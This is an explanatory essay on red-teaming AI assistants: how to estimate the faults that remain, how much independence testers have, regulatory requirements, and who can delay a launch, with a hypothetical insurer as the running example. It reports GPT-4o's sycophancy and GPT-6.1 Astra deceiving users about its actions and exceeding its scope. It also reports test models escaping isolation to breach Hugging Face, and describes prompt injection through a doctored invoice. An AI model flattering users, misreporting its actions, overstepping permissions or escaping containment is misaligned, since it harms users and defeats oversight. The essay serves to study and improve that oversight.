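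Even under ideal conditions, 12 shared faults are too few for a precise estimate. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130 faults in total, which would leave 7 to 72 unfound.

The method also assumes that outsiders are no more likely to find a fault the insiders found than one the insiders missed. Shared habits break this assumption. Both groups may have read the same articles about jailbreaks and tried the same tricks in English, so they find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimated total number of faults too low.

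Suppose the assistant really has 200 faults, of which 50 are easy to find and 150 are hard. The insiders find 30 easy and 10 hard ones, and the outsiders find 20 easy and 10 hard ones. Within each category, which faults each group finds is random. We would expect both groups to find 12 of the same easy faults (30 × 20 / 50) and at most one or two of the same hard ones. The insurer would see almost the same figures as before and conclude that about 40 faults remained, when the real number was over 140.

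Separate specialisms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Suppose instead that the assistant has only 70 faults, 40 in its software and 30 in its advice. The insiders are mostly engineers and find 32 software faults and 8 advice faults. The outsiders are mostly insurance experts and find 8 software faults and 22 advice faults. We would expect both groups to find about six of the same faults in each category, or 12 altogether. The formula would again estimate a total of about 100 faults, with 42 still to be found, when only 12 actually remained.

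The insurer can correct for specialisms by estimating each category separately. This gives 32 × 8 / 6, or about 43 faults, for software and 8 × 22 / 6, or about 29, for advice, which together come close to the true total of 70. Shared habits are harder to correct for, because nobody has a list of the hard faults that both groups overlooked. A third team with a very different background would help. If it found many faults on neither list, the insurer would know its first estimate was too low.

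All these figures depend on what counts as one fault. An instruction in white text, one in tiny print and one in a photograph could count as three faults, or as one if restricting the forwarding tool would stop them all. Counting faults by the repair they need is probably more useful to the engineers. The total also doesn't measure severity, and the insurer would worry more about another way to steal a claims file than about forty-two rude replies.

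*STADS* describes another measure, the probability that the next test will reveal something new, which suits automated testing better because it does not need two teams. A common estimate is the number of faults found exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 10,000 automated attacks have produced 20 such faults, the next attack has about a 0.2% chance of exposing a new fault. When the probability gets very low, the insurer has found most of what the program can find and would do better to change the method or the people than to keep running it.

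## Whether testers can report bad news

An estimate of the faults that remain depends on testers reporting what they find. The insurer's estimate of 100 faults was based on 40 found by its staff and 30 found by an outside firm, with 12 in common. If a manager who wants to launch on time persuades the staff to drop ten awkward findings, none of which the outside firm has made, the formula gives 75 faults (30 × 30 / 12). The insurer would then think it had 27 left to find instead of 42, even though ten faults its staff had found are missing from its records.

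Companies often bring in outsiders to guard against this. But outsiders aren't automatically independent, since a company can still affect their pay, access or position.

### What can hold a tester back

The insurer pays its own testers and decides whom to promote. A manager can tell them not to test the forwarding tool, or move them to another project. Their employment contracts probably forbid them to tell customers what they find.

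An outside firm doesn't depend on the insurer for a salary, but it may want next year's contract. The insurer sets the scope of the firm's test, so it can leave out the forwarding tool there too, and it can close the test copy before the firm has finished. A confidentiality agreement may cover everything the firm learns, and the insurer may keep the right to approve anything the firm publishes.

These pressures are much stronger at some firms than at others. A firm that earns 2% of its income from the insurer can risk annoying it, but one that earns 40% may have to lay off staff if the insurer leaves. Test reports don't normally include the share of the firm's income that comes from the client.

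In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. One extract allows assessors to use their work for non-commercial research, but they must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI's confidential information includes the assessor's findings, anything an unreleased model produces, and the terms of the contract.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has the power to block reports, but METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published theirs after such a review. Readers still can't tell what a review removed or whether OpenAI blocked other reports.

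Another, more generous extract lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a version that is already public, and it ends confidentiality for most information after two years. A tester with this contract could find a fault before launch, wait for the release, reproduce the fault on the public version and publish it, but customers would already be using the product by then.

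### What 17 testers in China described

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees were five internal red teamers, three engineers who also did red teaming, a product manager, two testers at outsourcing firms, five university researchers and an outside expert in risk management. The team found the first participants through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others.

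From these interviews, Ren and colleagues identify three ways in which organisations weaken red teaming. The most dramatic is resistance to findings that would be expensive to act on. Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, when fixing a serious flaw could mean redoing months of work.

One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team made weather-forecasting software produce fake disaster warnings with some entertaining touches, and the managers thought they might use the idea to promote the product on social media. Then the team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied the system. The flaw was in the basic design, and the defenders couldn't repair it. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks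 to stop.

Both men worked for outsourcing firms, so the study's clearest examples of pressure to go easy on a product come from outsiders, who are supposed to be free of it. Insiders also felt pressure. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required, which caused a lot of tension. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides, but she didn't describe anyone telling her to lose.

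The second problem is minimum compliance, which Ren and colleagues call "organizational mediocracy". An engineer at an online shopping company said her employer aimed to be the second least compliant firm in its industry. It expected regulators to leave it alone as long as another firm was worse, and it thought the safest product would be less pleasant to use.

Minimum compliance can also limit what testers look for. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a list of keywords that an automated commenter must not use, and they discussed nothing beyond those keywords. The risk expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms for a government chatbot and wrote prompts to see whether it would repeat them. These testers could report every forbidden word and still miss harms that were not on the list.

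The third problem is inertia, which comes from familiarity. One participant argued that testers who know how developers trained a model become less creative, because they look for faults where they expect them from the training. This is a standard argument for hiring outsiders. However, the participant was a university researcher, so he was describing other people's work rather than his own experience as an employee.

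The risk expert described a different kind of inertia. His manager told the testers to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have blocked any attack described online. That assumption is risky. The Air Force team broke into Multics a second time through a flaw introduced during repairs, and repeating an old attack takes almost no effort.

Low status makes bad news harder to report. In one project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior defending engineers, and in another the red team was four part-time interns. An intern who finds a flaw in the basic design has to tell people with far more authority that they should rebuild the product.

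The study includes only two testers from outsourcing firms, so it can't show whether outsiders come under more pressure than insiders, or how often either group is pressured. More than half of the participants had done this work for less than a year. Two gave the same job, team size and subject, and may well have been colleagues. The researchers did not interview the managers who gave the orders, and some of the conditions, such as government keyword lists, may be less common outside China. The interviews do establish that clients and bosses sometimes put pressure on outside testers, so an outside report isn't necessarily free of it.

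### Are outsiders freer to speak?

The case for outsiders' independence can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who depend on a company have a reason to soften bad news about its products.
2. Employees depend on the company more than outside testers do.
3. Testers with less reason to soften bad news will report it more fully.
4. Their reports will reach the people who decide about the product.
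5. So outside testers will give those people a truer account than employees would.

Testers who depend on the company whose AI they test have a motive to stay quiet about its faults. But many testers take pride in finding faults, and a security firm known for missing them may lose customers. A firm known for leniency could also attract customers who mainly want a clean report to show to somebody else.

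Employees are more dependent on the insurer than some outsiders are, but not all. A professor with a permanent post and no funding from the insurer has little to fear from it. A small firm with one large client may be in a weaker position than an employee, because in many countries an employer needs a reason to dismiss someone, whereas a client can let a contract run out.

Testers who are willing to speak may still not give a fuller report, because they can report only what they find. An outsider who never sees the forwarding tool will report honestly on the chat window but miss the more serious fault in the tool. An employee might notice the tool while reading the code for something else.

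The report also may not reach the right people. If the product manager hired the firm, the report probably goes to that manager, who can summarise it for the board in a single reassuring line.

Supporters of internal teams can therefore reply that a protected employee may be freer to report bad news than a contractor, whose influence usually ends with the final report. If the insurer's chief tester reports to the board's risk committee, receives no bonus for launches, and can be dismissed only by that committee, she can raise the same fault at every meeting until somebody repairs it, and then check the repair.

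This is a good reply if the aim is to inform the company, but less convincing if it is to inform customers, who can't see how well the company protects its chief tester and will never read her reports. The company could also withdraw the protection at the next reorganisation. An outsider with a right to publish can tell the public things that even the best-protected employee has to keep confidential.

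### Ways to protect testers

Companies and regulators have tried several protections for testers. The evidence for them is mostly examples, because neither Ren and colleagues nor the companies compare testers who have a given protection with similar testers who lack it.

Internal testers can report to someone outside the product team, as Microsoft's AI Red Team does. This takes away the launch manager's power over their pay and careers. Some conflict of interest remains because both teams ultimately answer to the same senior executives, who also want the product to launch.

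A written right to escalate lets testers bypass a manager who won't listen. The strongest example is in the European Union (EU)'s Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which makes selected financial firms undergo "threat-led penetration tests", realistic attacks on their live systems. Under the EU's standards for these tests, the testers must report at least weekly to both the small control team that manages the test for the firm and the test managers, who work for a public authority. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the firm can't end it without the agreement of the testers and the test managers.

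The defenders do not know that the test is happening, so they can't ask the attackers to hold back. These rules would have made it much harder for the weather-software client to stop an embarrassing attack. A firm's control team leader may suspend a test if it threatens to damage data or disrupt important services, but the authority would know.

Testers can escalate a finding to someone with authority, but that person may still overrule it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

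Testers can also have more say over the scope, as they do in OpenAI's independent evaluations. In the European tests, the firm drafts the scope and the authority must approve it. An outside specialist in current threats then proposes ways real criminals might attack, and the control team leader picks at least three after hearing from the testers and the authority. This is slower than letting testers attack whatever they like, but it stops the firm from quietly leaving out its weakest system and the testers from spending all their time on their favourite attacks.

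Payment can also put pressure on testers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. A fixed fee removes the most direct temptation to please the client, but assessors may still hope for another contract.

A bug bounty, by contrast, pays people only for bad news, so they have no reason to hide a fault that qualifies. But the rules determine which faults are worth reporting. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts certain prompt injection attacks only if they work at least 50% of the time. The garage's invoice worked 15% of the time, so it would not qualify under such a rule, even though a criminal who sent seven invoices would have about a 68% chance of receiving a claims file (1 − 0.85⁷). A company needs some threshold to keep out reports it can't reproduce, but a tester on a fixed fee could report the invoice anyway.

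Publication rights matter most when a company ignores what testers tell it privately. OpenAI requires written approval to publish, which gives outsiders little leverage before a release. The insurer could give its testers more leverage by objecting only to the publication of customers' personal details and faults it has not yet repaired, and by setting a date after which it could no longer delay publication. Criminals might then read about a fault it had failed to fix in time, but that risk would also give it an incentive to fix faults before the date.

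People who test a product without a contract are the freest to publish, but companies can threaten them most easily. A company might close their accounts or accuse them of breaking into its computers. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It would also fit someone who looks for security flaws in the insurer's chat window better than someone who collects wrong answers about burst pipes.

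Employees need a different kind of legal protection, because their employer can punish them without going to court. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists whistleblower protection among the measures expected of companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

The cheapest useful step for our insurer would be to let internal and outside testers send their reports directly to the board's risk committee. This would cost almost nothing, and it would have made it harder for a manager to drop the ten findings.

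### How separate must a tester be?

Four sets of rules differ on whether testers can report bad news: NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards agency; the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, for American banks; DORA, for European financial firms; and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), for developers of general-purpose AI models.

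| Rules | Who may do the testing | Whom they cover | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, Measure 1.3 | Internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Voluntary |
| US bank guidance | Objective experts with enough independence and influence | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Not enforceable |
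| DORA, threat-led tests | Approved internal testers or external ones, with external testers every three tests | Financial firms that authorities select | Binding |
| EU code | Independent external evaluators as well as the company's own, with two exceptions | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A voluntary way to meet binding duties |

Measure 1.3 is the least demanding. A company could meet it by using an engineer who works alongside the developers but did not help build the assistant, even if their manager also decides her pay. NIST also wants companies to consult users, outside experts and affected communities, but only "as necessary" for the level of risk the company accepts. NIST is revising the framework, so this wording may change.

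The American bank guidance has a better definition. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to question a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. Most definitions of independence leave out the last condition. The man who tested the weather software had the skill to find a fundamental flaw but no power to make anyone fix it, so by this standard he could not mount an effective challenge, however independent his firm was on paper.

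The Federal Reserve adds that the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This supports the view that a strong internal team can do the job. It could also make it easier for a bank to keep its reviewers close to its developers.

Unfortunately, this definition doesn't officially apply to products like the insurer's assistant, even at a bank. The current guidance, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced the 2011 version in April 2026. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to work out suitable controls. Supervisors also won't criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, though banks can still get into trouble for breaking the law or managing risks unsafely.

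DORA is the only one of the four with direct legal force over an insurer, and according to the ECB (2025) it has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires all but the smallest financial firms to have independent parties test their computer systems, at least once a year for systems behind critical or important functions. The testers may be employees if the firm gives them enough resources and avoids conflicts of interest. The Dutch financial markets regulator, AFM, takes this to mean that internal testers must have no vested interest in the results. An employee who would earn a bonus if the assistant launched on time would presumably fail that condition.

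The threat-led tests have stricter rules. A selected firm must normally undergo one at least every three years. If it wants to use its own employees as testers, the authority must approve them and check for conflicts of interest, and the specialist who studies likely threats must come from outside. The internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group for the past 12 months. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal (European Union, 2025), so a firm can't meet a requirement for external testers by adding an outsider to its own team. The largest banks must use external testers every time.

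External testers must normally supply at least five references from earlier jobs. This keeps out beginners, but it may also make testers less independent, because it gives a testing firm another reason to stay on good terms with its clients.

Threat-led tests are mandatory only for insurers that have more than €1.5 billion in annual premiums and more than €10 billion set aside for future claims, and that also meet further size criteria. A test would include the assistant only if it supported one of the insurer's critical or important functions, and claims handling may well be one. Even then, the attackers might use a doctored invoice to steal a claims file, but they would have no reason to ask the assistant about a burst pipe.

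The EU code comes closest to requiring independent attacks on AI itself, though it covers models and not the products built on them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers who sign the code must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risks. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without adequate access, even independent evaluators who are free to speak may see too little to have anything to report.

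A developer can skip the outside evaluators if it has shown that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The second exception could matter a good deal, because qualified testers are scarce and the developer has some influence over how attractive the work is. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the people who led the drafting describe the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign must meet the law's requirements another way.

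The insurer falls outside the code because it did not develop the model. It might benefit indirectly if its supplier had signed, but the supplier's evaluators would know nothing about the forwarding tool.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

The newest commitments on testing come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of checks on its most advanced models: controls that monitor the models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives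 the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will implement their internal controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

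The board committee is potentially the most useful part of the accord for testers. If both the internal team and the outside auditor report to directors who do not run the company, an executive will find it harder to suppress their findings. But the accord doesn't give individual testers a right to address the committee, and the companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors still have a reason to please the companies that might rehire them.

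Nobody can force a company to keep these promises. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, although Trump called it morally binding. The accord also leaves open what an auditor must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards.

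An auditor hired under the accord might never attack the system, because reading records could be enough to check much of a company's controls, monitoring and detection. At a firm like our insurer, an auditor could confirm that a red team had tested the upload feature, someone had recorded the invoice attack as serious, and an engineer had marked it as repaired. Even then, an instruction hidden in a photograph could still make the system send the claims file to a stranger.

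American banks already separate these jobs. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, internal auditors judge whether a bank's checks on its models are rigorous, and other people generally do the checks. Auditors can discover what attackers usually can't, such as whether managers changed a severity rating after a testers' meeting or closed a finding without fixing the problem. But if the companies hire only auditors, independent people will examine the paperwork while the companies' own employees carry out all the attacks.

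The accord's wording allows for more than this, because it refers to an "auditor or evaluator", and an evaluator could be a firm that attacks models for a living. A company could also ask its auditor to plant a known fault, or launch a surprise attack, and see whether the internal team noticed and reported it. That would test the monitoring and the reporting line together, and the evidence wouldn't depend on what employees felt able to write down.

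## Testing before launch and the power to delay it

A finding can change a launch only if it arrives while engineers still have time to act on it and reaches someone who can move the date. A board committee that hears about a leak the day after launch can only limit the damage.

### From threat list to written decision

OpenAI has published much of its release process. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harms, chiefly from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. The insurer faces less severe risks but could follow a similar sequence of steps.

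| Step | What OpenAI does | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat list at design | Staff identify plausible routes to severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether they work | Security, product and claims staff list results that must never occur, and the head of risk approves the list |
| Internal tests on early builds | Staff run automated tests with warning levels set beforehand | Internal testers attack each week's build and report to the head of risk |
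| External campaign on a near-final version | Outside evaluators may test the model or its safeguards | An outside firm attacks the test copy, within a scope the head of risk approves |
| Severity ratings | An internal advisory group judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability | Testers propose a rating and the head of risk confirms it |
| Fixes | Staff add safeguards and report on the risk that remains | Engineers repair the faults |
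| Retest | The advisory group can ask for more evidence that the safeguards work | The testers who found each fault attack the repair |
| Written decision | The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the company records the advisory group's reasoning | A named executive signs the decision and the reasons for it |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the advisory group in the table, can recommend a launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. But OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group explicitly has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse the leaders' decision. OpenAI said in February 2025 that the board's Safety and Security Committee could also delay a major release until the company had resolved safety concerns.

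Outside testing is the least certain step, because OpenAI promises it only where the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, says only that the company "may" consult outside experts.

Under a stricter rule in the same document, OpenAI's written decision must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation might stop holding. The insurer could borrow this rule by approving the assistant on condition that the forwarding tool sends files only to verified addresses. If an engineer later added a second way to send files, the approval would lapse.

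Early testing helps only if someone acts on the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's testers recorded what they found during the weekly tests of Bing Chat and worked with the teams responsible for measuring and reducing each risk. Those teams changed what they investigated next in response to new findings. A single report at the end would have given them little chance to do so.

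OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. An agent can do damage even when only employees use it, so a review just before public release could come too late to prevent that damage.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update that some of its testers had doubts about, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a fairly frank account of how this happened.

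The update combined several changes to GPT-4o, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes seem to have made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth.

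The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also had internal experts, experienced model designers who knew its rules for model behaviour well, talk to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. They were not a red team, since their job was to judge how the model behaved in ordinary use. OpenAI says it uses red teaming for frontier models and risky new features, and it reports no red-team findings about this update.

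Insiders noticed something wrong, although supporters of outside testing expect them to be too used to a product to see its faults. Knowing how GPT-4o normally responded may well have helped them. But they had no measurement to counter the good scores, and OpenAI launched the model because users had liked it. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

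OpenAI now says launching the update was the wrong call. The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts. That seems right, and the test results were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other measures, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to flatter people could do well on such a test because it flattered them.

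This is easier to see afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say how often its experts felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. It also doesn't say who approved the launch, which is one of the questions Georgetown Law wants answered.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its corrections and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

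### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Better evidence came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done.

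According to a Wall Street Journal report, excerpted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, researchers raised concerns about the new model during internal testing. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also continued without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

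Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The insurer could face the same trade-off. Customers would like an assistant that keeps trying until their documents get through, but it might try an address nobody has approved.

The published accounts describe the testing as internal and don't mention outside testers. Jain gave the reasons for the decision, but the accounts don't name who made it or say whether anyone argued for launching. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the Journal did not identify the two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse. Without the scores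 and the pass marks, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was close.

Still, OpenAI's use of deception tests had changed since GPT-4o. In early 2025, the company used them more to track progress than to block launches. In 2026, deception helped stop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, as OpenAI had promised. The company had also promised to hold back a model that scored well but worried its testers, which was harder to do. Astra's case did not show whether OpenAI would keep that part of the promise, because the model's scores were bad too.

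OpenAI also gave up fairly little by delaying. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and OpenAI planned to train future models from the same base. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company with no product on the market would give up much more by waiting.

OpenAI's testers had meanwhile become less separate from the people who build its models. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint, describes a July 2026 reorganisation that put safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* adds that the company later broke up its preparedness team. OpenAI still shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under the new reporting line, but one good decision made under intense public scrutiny is weak evidence that this structure will never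 prevent a similar one.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* quotes Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, who wants independent, government-approved regulators to verify safety, and Gina Neff of Cambridge, who calls independent tests critical. Their proposals would matter most when a company wanted to launch over its testers' objections.

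### Should testers have a veto?

The simplest way to give testers power is to let them block a launch. They know the faults best and usually have less to gain from meeting the launch date. Launching with a fault can do permanent harm, such as showing a stranger someone's medical file, while a delay is temporary. A veto would also give product managers a reason to involve testers early, when objections are still easy to address.

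thezvi wants many veto points, at several levels of a company, including board members and technical staff. Suppose five people can each block a launch, and each would spot a dangerous product 60% of the time. If they judge independently, at least one of them will stop it about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). But if each also wrongly blocks 5% of safe products, together they will block about 23% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). People who have worked in the same company and read the same test results won't judge independently, so both figures would be lower in practice.

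False alarms are a particular problem when the evidence is a feeling. If 10 of 100 chatbot updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of the bad ones and 27 of the good ones, then 27 of their 35 warnings are false alarms. A company that cancelled every update they disliked would mostly be cancelling good ones. If it instead spent three days investigating each warning, it would lose 105 days, or about 13 for each bad update the testers flagged. That delay might be well worth it for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but for the insurer it would depend on the fault.

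Testers also aren't held responsible for what customers lose when a launch is delayed. The insurer's assistant might help someone report a flood at three in the morning, when the call centre is closed. A tester who is blamed for all leaks from the assistant, but gets no credit when it helps that customer, will tend to block too much.

One objection to a veto is that it could make testers less willing to raise concerns. If a single tester can stop a launch, the manager has more reason to pressure that tester or to choose someone more agreeable next time. Testers may also keep small doubts to themselves if mentioning them would stop the launch. This is a good reason to separate the right to raise a concern from the power to block a launch.

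One compromise is to agree on launch-blocking criteria before anyone knows the test results. That way, nobody has to win an argument for delay in the last week before launch, and a manager who wants to launch anyway has to break a written rule. OpenAI's warning levels work partly like this, although the advisory group still uses its judgement. The company says it has treated models as having reached a dangerous level when it could not rule out that they had.

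Criteria don't help with faults nobody predicted, as happened with GPT-4o, and the company that wrote them can change them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' abilities outpaced its control of them, but rolled back that commitment in February 2026. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

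OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting those rules after Astra had neared their "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. In the July breach, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the rules before any model reached the critical level, so the rewrite doesn't necessarily weaken them. Finding out would require comparing the old and new thresholds.

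A delay can also have a condition for ending it. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements, and restarted one on 28 August. Such a condition gives engineers a goal and makes it harder for a manager to end the pause out of impatience.

Another compromise leaves the decision with an executive, who must answer any dissent in writing. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptable, partly do this for training. According to thezvi's summary, they allow for dissents and require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. With GPT-4o, an executive who had to explain in writing why the experts' unease didn't matter might have noticed that none of the good results measured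 what the experts were uneasy about.

The insurer could sensibly combine these ideas. A fault on the agreed list would block launch. For anything else, the chief tester could impose one delay of up to five working days, after which a named executive would have to decide whether to launch and give reasons. This would let testers investigate a hunch before they could prove it, without holding up the product indefinitely.

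### How much time testers get

The power to delay matters more when testing time is short. Georgetown Law cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing. Customers also started using OpenAI's Deep Research tool and GPT-4.1 that year before the company had published safety reports on them.

Release dates give a rough idea of the change in pace. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it began recruiting outside testers. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra a month after GPT-6 Astra. This isn't a fair comparison of testing time, because GPT-4 was a much bigger step and testing of one model can overlap with the release of another. But in the July 2026 memo that aidatumpoint quotes, OpenAI itself said that "release cycles have come down greatly" and that demands on safety keep increasing.

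OpenAI can reply that a week of testing now covers more than it used to. For GPT-6 Astra, it repeated old jailbreaks and ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers. In November 2026 it said that its stricter safety requirements were slowing releases. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports that claim, but OpenAI has not published how many days its testers now get.

Automation shortens only some of the work. Claims handlers still have to judge the doubtful answers, engineers need time to find the cause of a fault, and testers need time to attack the repaired system. UK AISI, for example, ran short of time when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

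### Four weeks and three findings

Suppose the insurer's assistant is due to launch in four weeks. The insurer has already agreed to block the launch if the assistant shows one customer's information to another or gives customers false assurances about their cover. Testing starts at once, and by the end of the first week the testers have three findings.

The first problem is that the assistant showed another customer's record in 2 of 200 claim lookups, both times because two customers shared a name and postcode. This blocks launch. At 100,000 lookups a year, a 1% failure rate would expose about 1,000 records. Engineers can fix it in three days by adding a short program, outside the model, that checks who owns a claim before releasing it. Software can then test the fix with 299 lookups in an evening. If the fix did nothing, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them showed the wrong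 customer's record.

The second problem is that the assistant falsely promises cover. Claims handlers marked 300 answers and found 9 in which it wrongly said the insurer would pay. At 40,000 such questions a year, that is about 1,200 false promises, so this problem blocks launch too. The engineers rewrite the instructions, and the handlers mark 300 new answers at five minutes each, which takes 25 hours. They still find two false promises. With two weeks left, the insurer narrows the product so that the assistant quotes the relevant clause and passes the customer to a person. The testers have time to check that it does this.

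The third is a rude reply, in which the assistant told a customer who had asked the same question three times to read the policy more carefully. This doesn't block launch, because it doesn't expose anything or mislead anyone. But the GPT-4o experts noticed a change in tone before anyone recognised the larger fault, so the testers spend half a day playing confused and upset customers. They find some curt answers and nothing worse. The insurer launches on time, with the rude reply on its list of things to fix.

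Now suppose testing starts in the fourth week, and the same findings arrive on Wednesday with launch due on Monday.

| Finding | Found in week one | Found in week four |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer's record | Blocks; repaired and retested | Blocks; a repair is possible by Monday, but a thorough retest is not |
| False promise of cover | Blocks until the insurer narrows the product | Blocks; no time to test a narrower product |
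| Rude reply | Does not block; testers look for a deeper fault | Does not block yet; nobody has looked for a deeper fault |

The faults are as serious as before, but the easy fixes are no longer available. The insurer could switch off claim lookups and questions about cover, but these are the main reasons to use the assistant, and even that change would need testing. It should delay the launch by two weeks, because launching with the leak would expose about 38 records in that time.

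Somebody will probably suggest reclassifying the false promise as a "customer experience" problem so that it no longer blocks the launch. The written rule makes this harder because an executive would have to sign the new rating and explain what had changed about the fault since Wednesday.

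## Testing after launch

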